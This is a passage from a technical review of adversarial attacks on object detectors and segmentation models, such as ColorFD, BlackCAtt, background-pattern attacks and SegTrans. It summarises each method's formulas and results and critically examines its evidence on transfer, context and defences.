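*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) hides aircraft in satellite and aerial photographs from detectors by restricting its changes to four small squares of solid colour on each aircraft. It is a query attack that repeatedly submits images to the victim model and uses the returned boxes and confidence scores. For each aircraft, the attack takes the highest confidence among the correct boxes. It then uses differential evolution to search for the square positions and colours that minimise the sum of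 these values over all aircraft in the picture.

The unguided version searches the whole bounding box. The "key-region" version first slides coloured squares across the box and records how much each one lowers the detector's confidence. It picks the most sensitive area, leaves the best colour there, and repeats the scan to find the next area. It then restricts the patches to these areas.

Scanning every aircraft takes many queries, so Guo and colleagues also built a "common-feature" map. They rotated and scaled images of 306 twin-engine jets so that the jets lined up, then averaged their key regions. They restricted three of the four patches to the map's highest-ranked areas and let the fourth go anywhere in the box.

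They tested the attack on 100 images with 407 aircraft, and counted an aircraft as hidden if no correctly labelled box overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.3. The success rates in per cent were:

| Aircraft | Search area | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 407 | Whole box | 71.50 | 70.76 | 95.09 |
| All 407 | Key regions | 78.87 | 79.61 | 88.21 |
| 306 jets | Whole box | 72.22 | 71.57 | 97.39 |
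| 306 jets | Common regions | 77.12 | 75.16 | 99.35 |
| 306 jets | Key regions | 78.10 | 80.39 | 87.91 |

With the same number and size of patches, searching only the key regions hid 30 more aircraft from YOLOv3u and 36 more from YOLOv5u, but 28 fewer from Faster R-CNN. This method also used more queries, because the scan needs queries in addition to those used in the search. The extra queries alone probably don't explain the gain, since the guided search improved only marginally when Guo and colleagues extended it from 100 to 150 rounds.

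Guo and colleagues attribute the drop on Faster R-CNN to its two-stage design. The attacker sees only the final scores, not the proposals, so the scan may misjudge which areas are sensitive. This explanation is plausible, since the common regions helped slightly on the same detector, which suggests that the problem is how the scan finds regions. But that gain was only six aircraft, and the search is random enough that some images needed several attempts. One two-stage detector and two YOLO models are also too few to show that the number of stages causes the drop.

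Targeting a sensitive location helped little without the right perturbation. Random noise in the key regions hid no more aircraft than noise placed without guidance, and on Faster R-CNN it hid fewer (5.41% against 11.30%). The scan finds places where a solid colour lowers confidence, but faint noise may not lower it in the same places.

The common-feature maps of all three detectors highlight the wings and the front and centre of the fuselage. Guo and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely on the same parts, but they compared the maps by eye. Wings and fuselage also make up most of an aircraft, so the maps would partly agree even if the detectors relied on different details. The test results also match a set of 306 jets, so Guo and colleagues apparently built the map from the same aircraft they then attacked.

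Agreement between the maps also doesn't show that attacks transfer, because each search used the outputs of the detector it attacked. Using YOLOv5u's map to guide an attack on Faster R-CNN would test whether the same region works for both detectors, while applying one detector's finished patches to the other without further queries would test whether the attack itself transfers.

### Transformer detectors

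A transformer detector can combine evidence from across the image, so the features behind a box may depend less on the pixels inside it. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025) presents AFOG, an attack on these detectors. AFOG learns an attention map as it runs and uses it to focus the perturbation on vulnerable parts of the image, wherever they are. It improved on versions without attention by up to 30.6%.

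AFOG makes no assumption about architecture and works on both transformer and convolutional detectors. This doesn't by itself mean that a perturbation computed on one kind of detector fools the other. The gain from attention is therefore evidence that some regions are more vulnerable than others, but not that these regions are the same in different models.

Jeong and colleagues tested transfer to a transformer detector, and the generator attacks in their experiments more than halved the average mAP50 of Faster R-CNN and DETR, the transformer. Like the generator in Chen and colleagues' comparison, these attacks used no boxes, object masks or detector for guidance.

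## Attacking object detectors through context and background

An attacker can hide a dog from a detector by changing only pixels outside the dog's bounding box. This is possible partly because the detector's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given output, can extend beyond the box. YOLOv2 divides a 416 by 416 pixel image into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts boxes from each cell. A cell covers only 32 by 32 pixels, but after many layers of convolution its prediction can draw on the whole image. SSD and Faster R-CNN also compute features for the whole image in one pass. The older R-CNN processed each proposed region separately, so it couldn't use the surroundings, but it was slower and less accurate.

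Detectors also learn which objects appear together and how they are usually arranged. Chairs often stand around tables, so a chair in the picture is evidence for a table. D-RISE maps, for example, showed detectors using a tap to find the sink below it.

### A patch in the corner

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tested whether an attacker can exploit this. They pasted a 100 by 100 pixel patch, less than 6% of the image, into the top left corner:

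$$x'=x\odot(1-M)+z\odot M$$

The mask *M* is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. The patch *z* replaces the original pixels and may have any colours, so there is no limit ε. For each class, the experiments used only photographs in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. The attack lowered the class's probability wherever the detector should have found an object of that class. The evaluation ignored false detections at the patch, so any fall in mAP had to come from how the detector handled the real objects.

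On PASCAL VOC photographs, the patch cut YOLOv2's mAP from 76.04 to 55.42. A white patch, random noise and an unrelated object pasted in the same place each left mAP between 75.93 and 76.33. A single patch per class, reused on every test image, worked about as well, cutting mAP from 76.85 to 56.24.

The pasted object changed the scene's meaning but had no effect, whereas a meaningless optimised pattern did. This suggests that the attack depends more on the wide receptive field than on what the surroundings depict, although one object in a corner is a weak test of learned context. Saha and colleagues optimised each patch on the detector they attacked, so these are white-box results.

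### Does limiting context make a detector safer?

Saha and colleagues tried three ways to reduce YOLOv2's use of context. The crudest replaced the later convolution filters with 1×1 filters, which shrink the receptive field because they can't combine neighbouring cells. Another trained the model on photographs with objects pasted in from other scenes, so that the surroundings became a less reliable guide to the objects.

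Their main method, Grad-Defense, penalises the detector during training if a detection depends on features outside its box. For each cell of an intermediate feature map, it adds up the sizes of the gradients of the detection's confidence *s* and computes the cell's share of the total:

$$\hat\beta_{ij}=\frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}},\qquad \beta_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial F^k_{ij}}\right|,\qquad L_{\text{context}}=-\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{box}}\hat\beta_{ij}$$

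If the gradients add up to 6 inside a dog's box and 4 outside it, the loss is −0.6. Training pushes it towards −1, where the detection no longer depends on anything outside the box.

A separate patch was optimised for each class against each model. The table shows mAP with and without the patch, and includes ordinary adversarial training for comparison.

| YOLOv2 version | Clean | With patch | Fall |
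|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Trained on pasted objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| 1×1 filters | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.0 |

The 1×1 filters stopped the attack completely, which is good evidence that the attack works through the receptive field. But they also lowered the detector's score on clean images by 17 points, so under attack it scored only about 3 points higher than the standard detector. Grad-Defense is a better compromise because it halved the damage from the attack and lowered the clean score by less than one point.

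This makes the detector safer against patches placed away from the object. Saha and colleagues didn't test patches or faint perturbations on the object itself, and a detector that relies more on the object could be easier to fool there. Penalising gradients may also make patches harder to optimise without making the detector much less sensitive to them. Testing the defended YOLOv2 on patches made on the standard version would help to check this.

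### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

A corner patch shows that distant pixels can disrupt a detection, but not which pixels the detector normally uses. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) investigates this with an attack called BlackCAtt, which starts from a minimal sufficient pixel set, a set just large enough to still produce the detection when a neutral value replaces all other pixels.

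The tool ReX finds a set of pixels that is enough to produce a given detection. Like D-RISE, it hides parts of the image and needs only the detector's outputs. It ranks pixels by their responsibility for the detection, then restores them in that order until the detection returns. For example, if 2,000 pixels on a cat's face and 300 on the sofa are enough for the detector to report "cat", those 2,300 pixels are the set, and 87% of them lie on the cat.

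On COCO photographs with a single detection, 62.45% of YOLOv11's sets were at least partly outside the bounding box, compared with about 63% for RT-DETR, a transformer detector, and nearly 75% for Faster R-CNN. But a single pixel outside the box is enough for a set to count. The paper's averages by confidence level imply that about 86% of a YOLO set and 81% of an RT-DETR set lay inside the box. For YOLO, this share was 94% for the most confident detections and 53% for the least confident. So these detectors often use some context, but most of the pixels they need are in the box.

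Navaratnarajah and colleagues give another, less convincing argument for context. They measured the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the pixel set and the box, divided by the sum of their areas. It fell slightly as confidence rose, which they interpret as persistent dependence on context. However, a low value may only mean that the detector needs few pixels. For example, a set of 1,000 pixels entirely inside a box of 10,000 has a coefficient of only 0.18.

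### Changing the causal pixels inside and outside the box

To test whether these pixels are vulnerable, Navaratnarajah and colleagues blurred them, added noise, shifted them or changed their values, each in one step without further optimisation. On YOLO, changing the ones inside the box removed 7.8% of detections, and changing the ones outside removed 3.3%. Successful changes inside the box covered 3,001 pixels on average, while those outside covered only 948.

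The smaller area doesn't show that pixels outside the box are more sensitive, because the part of the set outside the box is usually smaller and the averages include only successful attacks. The success rates are hard to compare because more than a third of the images had no set pixels outside the box. If the 3.3% counts those images as failures, the rate on the remaining images is about 5.3%. A control that changed the same number of randomly chosen pixels would show whether belonging to the set matters.

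The difference between changing pixels inside and outside the box almost disappeared when success meant creating a false detection. Across the four kinds of change, pixels inside the box created false detections 2,856 times and pixels outside created them 2,708 times. On RT-DETR, changes in either place removed almost no detections (0.10% inside and 0.07% outside).

The full BlackCAtt attack searches the part of the set outside the box, the part inside, and the whole set. One version adds noise around the highest peaks of the responsibility map, then tries to make the change smaller. When the attacker sees only labels and boxes, BlackCAtt is far more successful than untargeted noise. With the same limit of 0.05 on a perceptual distance, noise in a band around the box removed 9.96% of YOLO's detections, while BlackCAtt removed 28.39% or more. BlackCAtt worked as well with maps from D-RISE,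 removing 32.67% of detections, as it did with maps from ReX. Some of its gain over noise may come from its longer search, which tries several regions and numbers of peaks for each image.

### What restricting the attack costs

Restricting existing attacks to the set tests its value more directly if the attacker also sees confidence scores. Sparse-RS is a query attack that changes a few pixels at random and keeps the changes that help. In these tests it could change 0.5% of the image's values. The table shows the share of detections removed and the average perceptual distance from the original image. A lower distance means the changes are less visible.

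| Victim and images | Success, unrestricted (%) | Success, restricted (%) | Distance, unrestricted | Distance, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, one detection | 76.9 | 64.1 | 0.241 | 0.065 |
| YOLOv11, several detections | 13.0 | 13.1 | 0.244 | 0.118 |
| RT-DETR, one detection | 18.0 | 17.1 | 0.255 | 0.051 |

On YOLO images with one detection, the restriction lowered the success rate by nearly 13 points but made the change much less visible. Both versions changed the same number of values and had the same average L2 norm, so the location of the changes must explain the lower perceptual distance. In the other two rows, the restriction hardly affected success. Square Attack, which changes square blocks, showed a similar trade-off on YOLO. Its success rate fell from 27.7% to 24.0%, while the share of values it changed fell from nearly all to about 7%.

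The query counts for the restricted attacks also leave out the model calls needed to find the pixel set. Restricted Sparse-RS used an average of 268 queries to remove a detection on YOLO, compared with 432 for the unrestricted version, but finding the set takes about 2,125 more calls, which brings the total to roughly 2,400. The attacker can reuse the set to change a label or add a false detection, but pursuing all three goals still takes about 3,200 calls with the set, compared with 1,470 without it.

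These experiments don't show that targeting the set improves transfer. As with ColorFD, each search used the outputs of the detector it attacked, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues didn't try the sets or the finished images on another detector. The restricted attacks also don't test context on its own, because most of a set usually lies inside the box.

An image may also have several sufficient sets, and BlackCAtt attacks only one. A detector could then recognise the object from another set, as Jiang and colleagues found with image classifiers. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest this is one reason some of their attacks fail.

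### Replacing the whole background

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, do test transfer. They keep every object unchanged and replace the rest of the picture with a pattern *P*, which is the same for all images:

$$x'=x\odot M+P\odot(1-M)$$

Here *M* is 1 on the objects and 0 on the background. The pattern minimises

$$L=L_{\text{conf}}+\lambda L_{\text{box}}+\eta L_{\text{smooth}}$$

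The first term averages the confidence scores within each detected class and then across classes. If the detector finds two dogs with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and a cat with 0.6, the class averages are 0.7 and 0.6, and the term is 0.65. The second term adds each box's width and height and weights the sum by confidence, so it shrinks any boxes that remain. The third penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera can't capture very fine patterns.

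The pattern can change a background pixel value by up to 255 levels, compared with 16 in most attacks on classifiers, so anyone looking at the picture would notice it. The results therefore show the effect of replacing the background, and provide little evidence about whether faint perturbations there would transfer.

Lian and colleagues trained a pattern on each of 19 detectors with COCO training images and tested each pattern on all 19 with validation images. The table shows mAP50, averaged from the individual scores, for YOLOv3 and five sizes of YOLOv5, and for ten other detectors, including RetinaNet, Cascade R-CNN and Mask R-CNN.

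| Background | Six YOLO detectors | Ten other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Random noise | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Pattern made on Faster R-CNN | 48.1 | 39.1 |
| Pattern made on the victim itself | 27.7 | 39.3 |

A pattern made on Faster R-CNN did as much damage to the ten other detectors as patterns made on those detectors. This is strong transfer, but random noise also produced about half of the fall in mAP. On the YOLO detectors, the Faster R-CNN pattern lowered mAP only 5 points more than noise did, while their own patterns lowered it by about 26.

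Transfer in the other direction was weak. A pattern made on YOLOv5x left the ten other detectors at 45.7, less than 3 points lower than random noise did. The YOLO models came from one code library, and Faster R-CNN and the ten others from another. Detectors from the same library probably share backbones and training methods, which may explain the split better than backgrounds do. The largest fall that Lian and colleagues highlight, from 68.9 to 26.1 on YOLOv5x, is a white-box result.

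The attack often failed on objects surrounded by other objects, such as people in a bus. It replaces only the background, and these objects have little background near them.

They also displayed patterns on an LED screen behind a bottle of cola and measured the share of video frames in which a detector found the bottle. A pattern made on Faster R-CNN reduced this share to 41% or less on all 18 unseen detectors. However, random noise alone reduced Faster R-CNN's rate from 100% to 43%. A pattern made on YOLOv5s reduced Faster R-CNN's rate only to 61%, so it hid the bottle less well than noise.

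### Comparing the object with the background

Lian and colleagues also rendered a car in 3D and put the pattern on the car, on the background or on both. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, YOLOv3 never found the car when the pattern was on the background but always found it when the pattern was on the car. Other detectors still found the car in most frames with the pattern on the background, and Faster R-CNN found it in 97%.

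This doesn't show that the background is the better target, even for YOLOv3. The victim models are the same, but the two regions differ in area, and Lian and colleagues optimised the pattern for use as a background. As with masks on classifiers, a fair test would need equal areas and budgets, and a separate pattern optimised for each region.

### Changing other objects to support the wrong label

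The best-matched evidence that context helps transfer comes from attacks on several objects at once. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) makes a detector give an object a chosen wrong label, and changes or adds other detections, called helper objects, to make that label more plausible. For example, to get a bird labeled as a table, the attack might also get a second bird labeled as a chair and make the detector report another chair where there is nothing.

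They choose the helpers from a context graph, which they build by counting how often pairs of classes occur together in a dataset. In their example, a table is accompanied by a chair with probability 0.46, so "chair" is a likely label for a helper. If the plan needs a new object, they position and size it using the typical distances and sizes in the dataset. The graph doesn't have to come from the victim's training data, since the graphs for VOC and COCO were very similar (average correlation 0.90).

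The attack uses I-FGSM on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together and may change every pixel. It starts without helpers and adds one at a time until the victim outputs the wrong label or the attack reaches its limit of five. To know when to stop, the attacker checks the victim's labels and boxes, which takes two to six queries. Because of these queries, this is not strictly a transfer attack, although the victim's outputs don't directly guide the perturbation.

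Cai and colleagues compared three versions of the attack, using the same budgets and victim models. The first targets only the chosen object, the second also gives helper objects random labels and locations, and the third takes those labels and locations from the context graph. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, on six unseen detectors, including two transformers. The averages are calculated from the individual scores. The limit is the L-infinity budget, out of 255.

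| Version | VOC, limit 10 | VOC, limit 20 | VOC, limit 30 | COCO, limit 10 | COCO, limit 20 | COCO, limit 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen object only | 17.6 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 10.5 | 18.6 | 21.8 |
| Random helpers | 26.7 | 40.3 | 45.8 | 13.9 | 27.9 | 31.4 |
| Helpers from the context graph | 29.2 | 45.7 | 51.0 | 17.6 | 30.4 | 34.9 |

Helpers from the context graph raised success by 7 to 17 points over attacking the object alone, but random helpers account for most of that gain in five of the six columns. Random helpers don't make the wrong label more plausible, so their gain must have another cause, possibly repeated attempts. An attack with helpers gets another attempt each time it adds a helper, while the object-only attack apparently gets just one. Giving the object-only attack six different starting points would make the comparison fairer.

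The difference between random and plausible helpers is a better measure of context, because both versions get the same number of attempts. Plausible helpers did better by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, and in 34 of the 36 comparisons on individual victims. Unseen detectors therefore seem to share some learned context that an attacker can use. All three versions could change the whole image and differed only in the detections they aimed for, so this doesn't mean that the attacker should perturb the background.

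### Attacks that have to look consistent

A plausible scene matters more if the victim checks for one. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) detects attacks by looking for regions whose predicted labels don't fit the regions around them, such as two overlapping regions of one object with different labels. The check worked better when the detector proposed more regions, which gave it more context to compare. This defence therefore relies on context, whereas Saha and colleagues made a detector safer by limiting its use of context.

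*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) counts an attack as successful only if the victim gives the object the chosen label and a separate check, which uses a matrix of which classes occur together, finds no conflict among all the detected labels. Changing only one object may fool the detector but fail this check, so the attack also changes other "helper" objects. Unlike the attack of Cai and colleagues, it chooses these helpers without querying the victim.

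Labels that often occur together can still form an implausible scene, such as a table floating above its chairs. *GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers the layout of the whole scene. Given a target label, the attack first chooses which object to change, then generates several plans and scores each for how well its classes and positions fit together. Bao and colleagues report an average relative improvement of about 30% over earlier methods when attacking a single object, which would turn a success rate of 20% into 26%. They also report better results on more general attacks, both white-box and with no queries to the victim model.

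An attacker who knows about the check can also attack it directly. *ADC* (2021) describes a perturbation designed to change the detector's labels and make the features the check uses look normal for those labels.

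## Attacking segmentation models

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attacker who wants to erase a dog from the output has to change thousands of predictions with a single perturbation. Some pixels' labels flip in the first step and others stay correct until the end, so the attacker has to decide which pixels to target with the limited perturbation budget. Context also makes the attack harder. If a perturbation distorts a motorcycle, the model can still use the rider above it to recover the correct label.

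Early tests suggested that these attacks hardly transfer. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), targeted perturbations made on one network rarely worked on two others that had the same architecture but started training from different random weights. The paper suggests this may be because a perturbation concentrates on one region of the picture, while each model captures the spatial context differently.

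### Weighting pixels

PGD attacks on segmentation models usually average the cross-entropy loss over all pixels. The loss for one pixel is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the surrogate currently gives the true label, and its gradient with respect to that label's score has size 1 − *q*. A misclassified pixel with *q* = 0.1 therefore has nine times the gradient of a correctly classified pixel with *q* = 0.9, so much of the attack is spent on pixels that are already misclassified.

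Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, correct this by weighting the two groups separately:

$$L=\frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j\in\text{right}}L_j+\frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k\in\text{wrong}}L_k,\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

*H* and *W* are the image's height and width, and *t* is the current step out of *T*. The weight λ starts at zero, so only correctly classified pixels count, and rises almost to ½, where correctly and incorrectly classified pixels would count equally. Dense Adversary Generation, which drops each target once it is misclassified, corresponds to keeping λ at zero. Gu and colleagues found this works less well, because misclassified pixels can become correctly classified again when the attack ignores them.

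SegPGD was mainly meant for testing and training models with full access to them. Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *TranSegPGD*, added a second stage aimed at transfer. It measures how far each pixel's output has moved from its output on the clean photograph, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_i=\sum_c q_i(c)\,\ln\frac{q_i(c)}{p_i(c)}$$

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities of class *c* at pixel *i* on the clean and the altered image. The loss gives the weight 1 − β to pixels whose divergence is above the image's average and the smaller weight β to the others.

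In this example, a model labels each of four pixels of a dog as either "dog" or "grass". The table gives the probability of "dog" on the clean image, halfway through the attack and near its end.

| Pixel | Clean | Halfway | Gradient size halfway | Near the end | Divergence near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
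| 4 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.65 |

Halfway through the attack, the model already misclassifies pixels 3 and 4, yet they supply 73% of the gradient (1.6 of 2.2). In step 11 of 20, SegPGD's λ is 0.25, which reduces their share to 47%. Near the end, the model misclassifies all four pixels, so SegPGD gives them all the same weight. TranSegPGD now favours pixels 1 and 4, whose divergence exceeds the average of 1.41. Pixel 3 has the same probability as pixel 1, but the model's confidence on pixel 3 was low from the start, so its output there has changed much less.

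The second stage is based on the idea that models tend to fail on inputs far from their training data, so other models should also misclassify a pixel with a large divergence. But the divergence is computed on the surrogate, so a large value may reflect a peculiarity of that model.

Jia and colleagues compared the attacks on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. They used PSPNet and DeepLabV3, each with a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 backbone, as both surrogates and victims. The mIoU scores are averages calculated from the individual results. Without an attack, the average is 79.1.

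| Attack | Surrogate itself | Other architecture, same backbone | Different backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.7 | 4.8 | 33.3 |
| SegPGD | 1.7 | 2.8 | 32.6 |
| TranSegPGD | 1.3 | 2.6 | 31.1 |

Weighting pixels lowers the victim's mIoU by about 2 points when an attack transfers between backbones, but the change of backbone itself raises mIoU by almost 30. Momentum helps more than the weights do. When attacks were transferred from a PSPNet with ResNet-50 to one with ResNet-101, mIoU was 36.9 under PGD, 34.6 under TranSegPGD and 29.7 under plain MI-FGSM. Adding TranSegPGD's weights to MI-FGSM lowered it to 26.4. On the transformer models SegFormer and Segmenter, the weights lowered mIoU by a point or less, to 42.6 and 53.8.

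On the two ResNet-101 victim models, the divergence stage alone lowered mIoU by 0.8 and 1.4 points, and both stages together lowered it by 2.3 and 1.9. Jia and colleagues didn't test a version that divides the pixels at random, so it is unclear whether the divergence identifies the transferable pixels.

### Changing the scale and adding surrogates

Two methods that don't select pixels at all help transfer much more. *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (2021) introduced dynamic scaling, which varies the size of the picture during the attack. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, instead attack several surrogates at once with a method called EBAD. Since a model with a large loss would dominate the sum, EBAD gives surrogate *i* of *N* the weight

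$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_{j}L_j}{N L_i}$$

If one surrogate's loss is 60 and another's is 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, so each contributes 30.5 to the total. This gap is realistic for detectors, as YOLOv3's loss in targeted attacks was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, balancing the losses of these two models raised the average success rate of targeted attacks on five unseen detectors from 9.8% to 27.9%, without querying them.

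Segmentation models have similar losses, so balancing those losses matters less than the number of surrogates. The table shows mIoU on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, for two victim models with ResNet-101 backbones. The surrogates all had ResNet-50 backbones, and the perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Attack | Queries | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| PGD, one surrogate | 0 | 24.2 | 25.7 |
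| Dynamic scaling, one surrogate | 0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| EBAD, two surrogates | 0 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| EBAD, six surrogates | 0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| EBAD, six surrogates | 20 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

In the last row, the attacker adjusts the weights using the victim's outputs, so that result does not measure transfer. Queries make a larger difference in targeted attacks. Cai and colleagues tried to make the victim assign an unlikely label to the largest region in each scene, usually road or building. With five surrogates and no queries, the attack changed the predicted label to the chosen one for 24% of that region's pixels on PSPNet and 16% on DeepLabV3. With 20 queries, it did so for about 69% on both.

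### SegTrans: showing the surrogate only fragments

SegTrans, the October 2025 attack by Song and colleagues, hides most of the picture while it computes the perturbation. It divides the image into a grid of *N* cells, keeps one randomly placed rectangle in each cell and blacks out everything else. It makes *T* such copies at every step and adds up their losses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{j=1}^{T}L\big(f((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\,y\big)$$

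The mask *m*<sub>j</sub> is 1 inside the kept rectangles of copy *j* and 0 elsewhere. The defaults are 16 cells, 5 copies and squares of 32 by 32 pixels. In a 512 by 512 image, each cell measures 128 by 128 pixels, and each copy shows about 6% of the image. All five copies together show at most 31%. One square might contain part of the dog's ear and the next a bit of sofa, with the area between them masked out.

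The label map *y* in the formula covers the whole picture, including the black parts. The perturbation in a visible square can therefore also raise the loss by making the model mislabel pixels around the square.

Song and colleagues tested the attack on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes with FCN, PSPNet, DeepLabV1 and DeepLabV3+, each with MobileNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones. They used every model as both surrogate and victim, which gives 288 combinations, some of them white-box. They say the choice of surrogate has little impact, but the surrogate's backbone again makes a large difference. On VOC, attacks from FCN surrogates lowered the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone by 35 points when the FCN used MobileNet, 63 when it used ResNet-50 and 74 when it used ResNet-101.

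The main result for SegTrans is an average gain of 8.55% in transfer success over EBAD. Song and colleagues define success as clean mIoU minus mIoU under attack, so the gain is in points of mIoU. Across the twelve comparisons between different architectures and backbones, EBAD lowered mIoU by an average of 43.0 points and SegTrans by 51.6, a relative improvement of about 20%. SegTrans did better in all twelve, by 3 to 17 points. However, each comparison lists only one surrogate architecture, so it is unclear how many models EBAD had in its ensemble.

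### Larger perturbations within the same budget

SegTrans also changed the images more, although all the attacks had the same L-infinity limit of 8 levels out of 255. The table compares the root-mean-square change to a pixel value, calculated from the PSNR reported in the paper, with the average mIoU that DeepLabV3+ lost on VOC. The attacks used surrogates with FCN, PSPNet and DeepLabV1 architectures.

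| Attack | Limit | Root-mean-square change | mIoU lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 | 3.3 | 37.7 |
| EBAD | 8 | 3.3 | 47.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 8 | 6.2 | 50.2 |
| SegTrans | 8 | 7.6 | 60.7 |
| SegTrans | 4 | at most 4 | 48.4 |

SegTrans changed almost every value by the maximum allowed. When Song and colleagues halved that limit, which brought SegTrans's perturbation energy close to EBAD's, its lead over EBAD shrank from 13 points to 1, but it still led PGD by about 11. Showing fragments to the surrogate therefore probably helps transfer, but much of SegTrans's advantage over EBAD seems to come from its larger perturbations.

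### Ablations, defences and cost

Across a range of 1 to 256 cells, the number hardly mattered beyond 4, though 16 was best. Squares of 32 pixels worked best among sizes from 8 to 96. Going from 5 copies per step to 10 changed mIoU by less than a point. Success levelled off after about 5 attack steps and was highest at 10.

As a control, Song and colleagues replaced the masked copies with a completely black image. The resulting perturbation lowered mIoU by only 2.76 points, about as much as random noise (2.53). This rules out the black areas as the source of the effect, but gives little evidence about which visible fragments are useful. A better control would keep the same number of pixels visible in a single block, or choose the squares by saliency.

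The attacks left an undefended DeepLabV3+ with an mIoU between 13 and 18, and an adversarially trained one with an mIoU below 40. Song and colleagues conclude that adversarial training weakened the attack only slightly, but a score near 40 would be a considerable recovery. Two other defences, removing up to 90% of the victim's weights and adding noise to the altered images, barely changed the score under attack and lowered it on clean images.

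The paper reports that SegTrans runs within 6% of PGD's speed, but its measurements show a larger gap. SegTrans was 18% slower than PGD on VOC (1.93 images per second versus 2.36) and 23% slower on Cityscapes. It ran about twice as fast as EBAD. Even an 18% gap is surprisingly small for an attack that computes gradients on five copies per step, so the timings may include a lot of work that all the attacks share.

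### Does breaking up the object explain the transfer?

Song and colleagues offer two reasons why fragments help. The first is the "tight coupling" between objects, which lets a model use a rider to recognize a perturbed motorcycle. A perturbation computed on fragments has to work without relying on those links. The second is the "feature fixation" that they inferred from heat maps.

To test the coupling, they removed the background from the images, and the attack then succeeded more often. This fits their explanation, but removing the background also takes away evidence the model normally uses and produces a kind of image that was probably not in its training data. The model might then make more mistakes under any disturbance. Adding random noise to the same cut-out objects would show how much of the rise is due to the attack.

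The ablation on square size is also ambiguous. Squares larger than 32 pixels preserve more of each object and work less well, as the coupling account predicts. But larger squares also make the five copies more alike, and variation among copies greatly helps attacks on classifiers by itself. Masks that keep whole objects and hide everything between them would separate these two effects if they left as many pixels visible as the random squares do.

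SegTrans is compatible with the semantically consistent generative attack, although one destroys the object and the other preserves its outline, because they act at different stages. SegTrans destroys the object in the images that the surrogate sees. The generative attack stabilizes features inside the generator, the network that produces the perturbation, so that they keep the object's outline, which is meant to improve transfer. An attacker could do both by training a generator with the consistency loss while showing the surrogate only fragments of the generator's output.

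The results are also compatible because neither isolates semantics as the cause. In the generative attack, steadier features weren't associated with larger gains, and SegTrans changed the perturbation's energy and the gradients' variety along with the semantics.

### Perturbing one region to mislabel another

The context that helps a model repair an object can also carry an error to it. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, used this to mislabel cars by changing only the road and buildings. Their attack needs two masks, a perturbation mask *M* for the pixels it may change and a fooling mask *F* for the pixels it wants mislabelled, and the two must not overlap:

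$$\min_\delta\ \sum_{i\in F}L\big(f(x+M\odot\delta)_i,\,y^{*}_i\big)+\sum_{i\notin F}L\big(f(x+M\odot\delta)_i,\,\hat y_i\big)$$

The first sum pushes the car pixels towards a chosen label *y*\*, here the label of the nearest background. The second keeps every other pixel at its original prediction *ŷ*, so the model still labels the road as road.

They then forbade changes within a certain distance of any moving object. The table shows the percentage of target pixels that took the chosen label on Cityscapes, under an L-infinity attack that stopped once it reached 90%. FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet share a ResNet backbone, and all except FCN add a module that gathers context from across the image. DRN widens its receptive field with spaced-out filters.

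| Network | Clean mIoU | No gap | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 64 | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 67 | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 73 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 72 | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

A wider gap also leaves fewer pixels to perturb, so the decline along each row isn't due to distance alone. The differences between networks are more informative. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but DANet is far easier to fool from a distance than FCN despite being hardly more accurate. DRN is also easier to fool than FCN, although it is slightly less accurate. The way a network gathers context seems to matter more than its accuracy.

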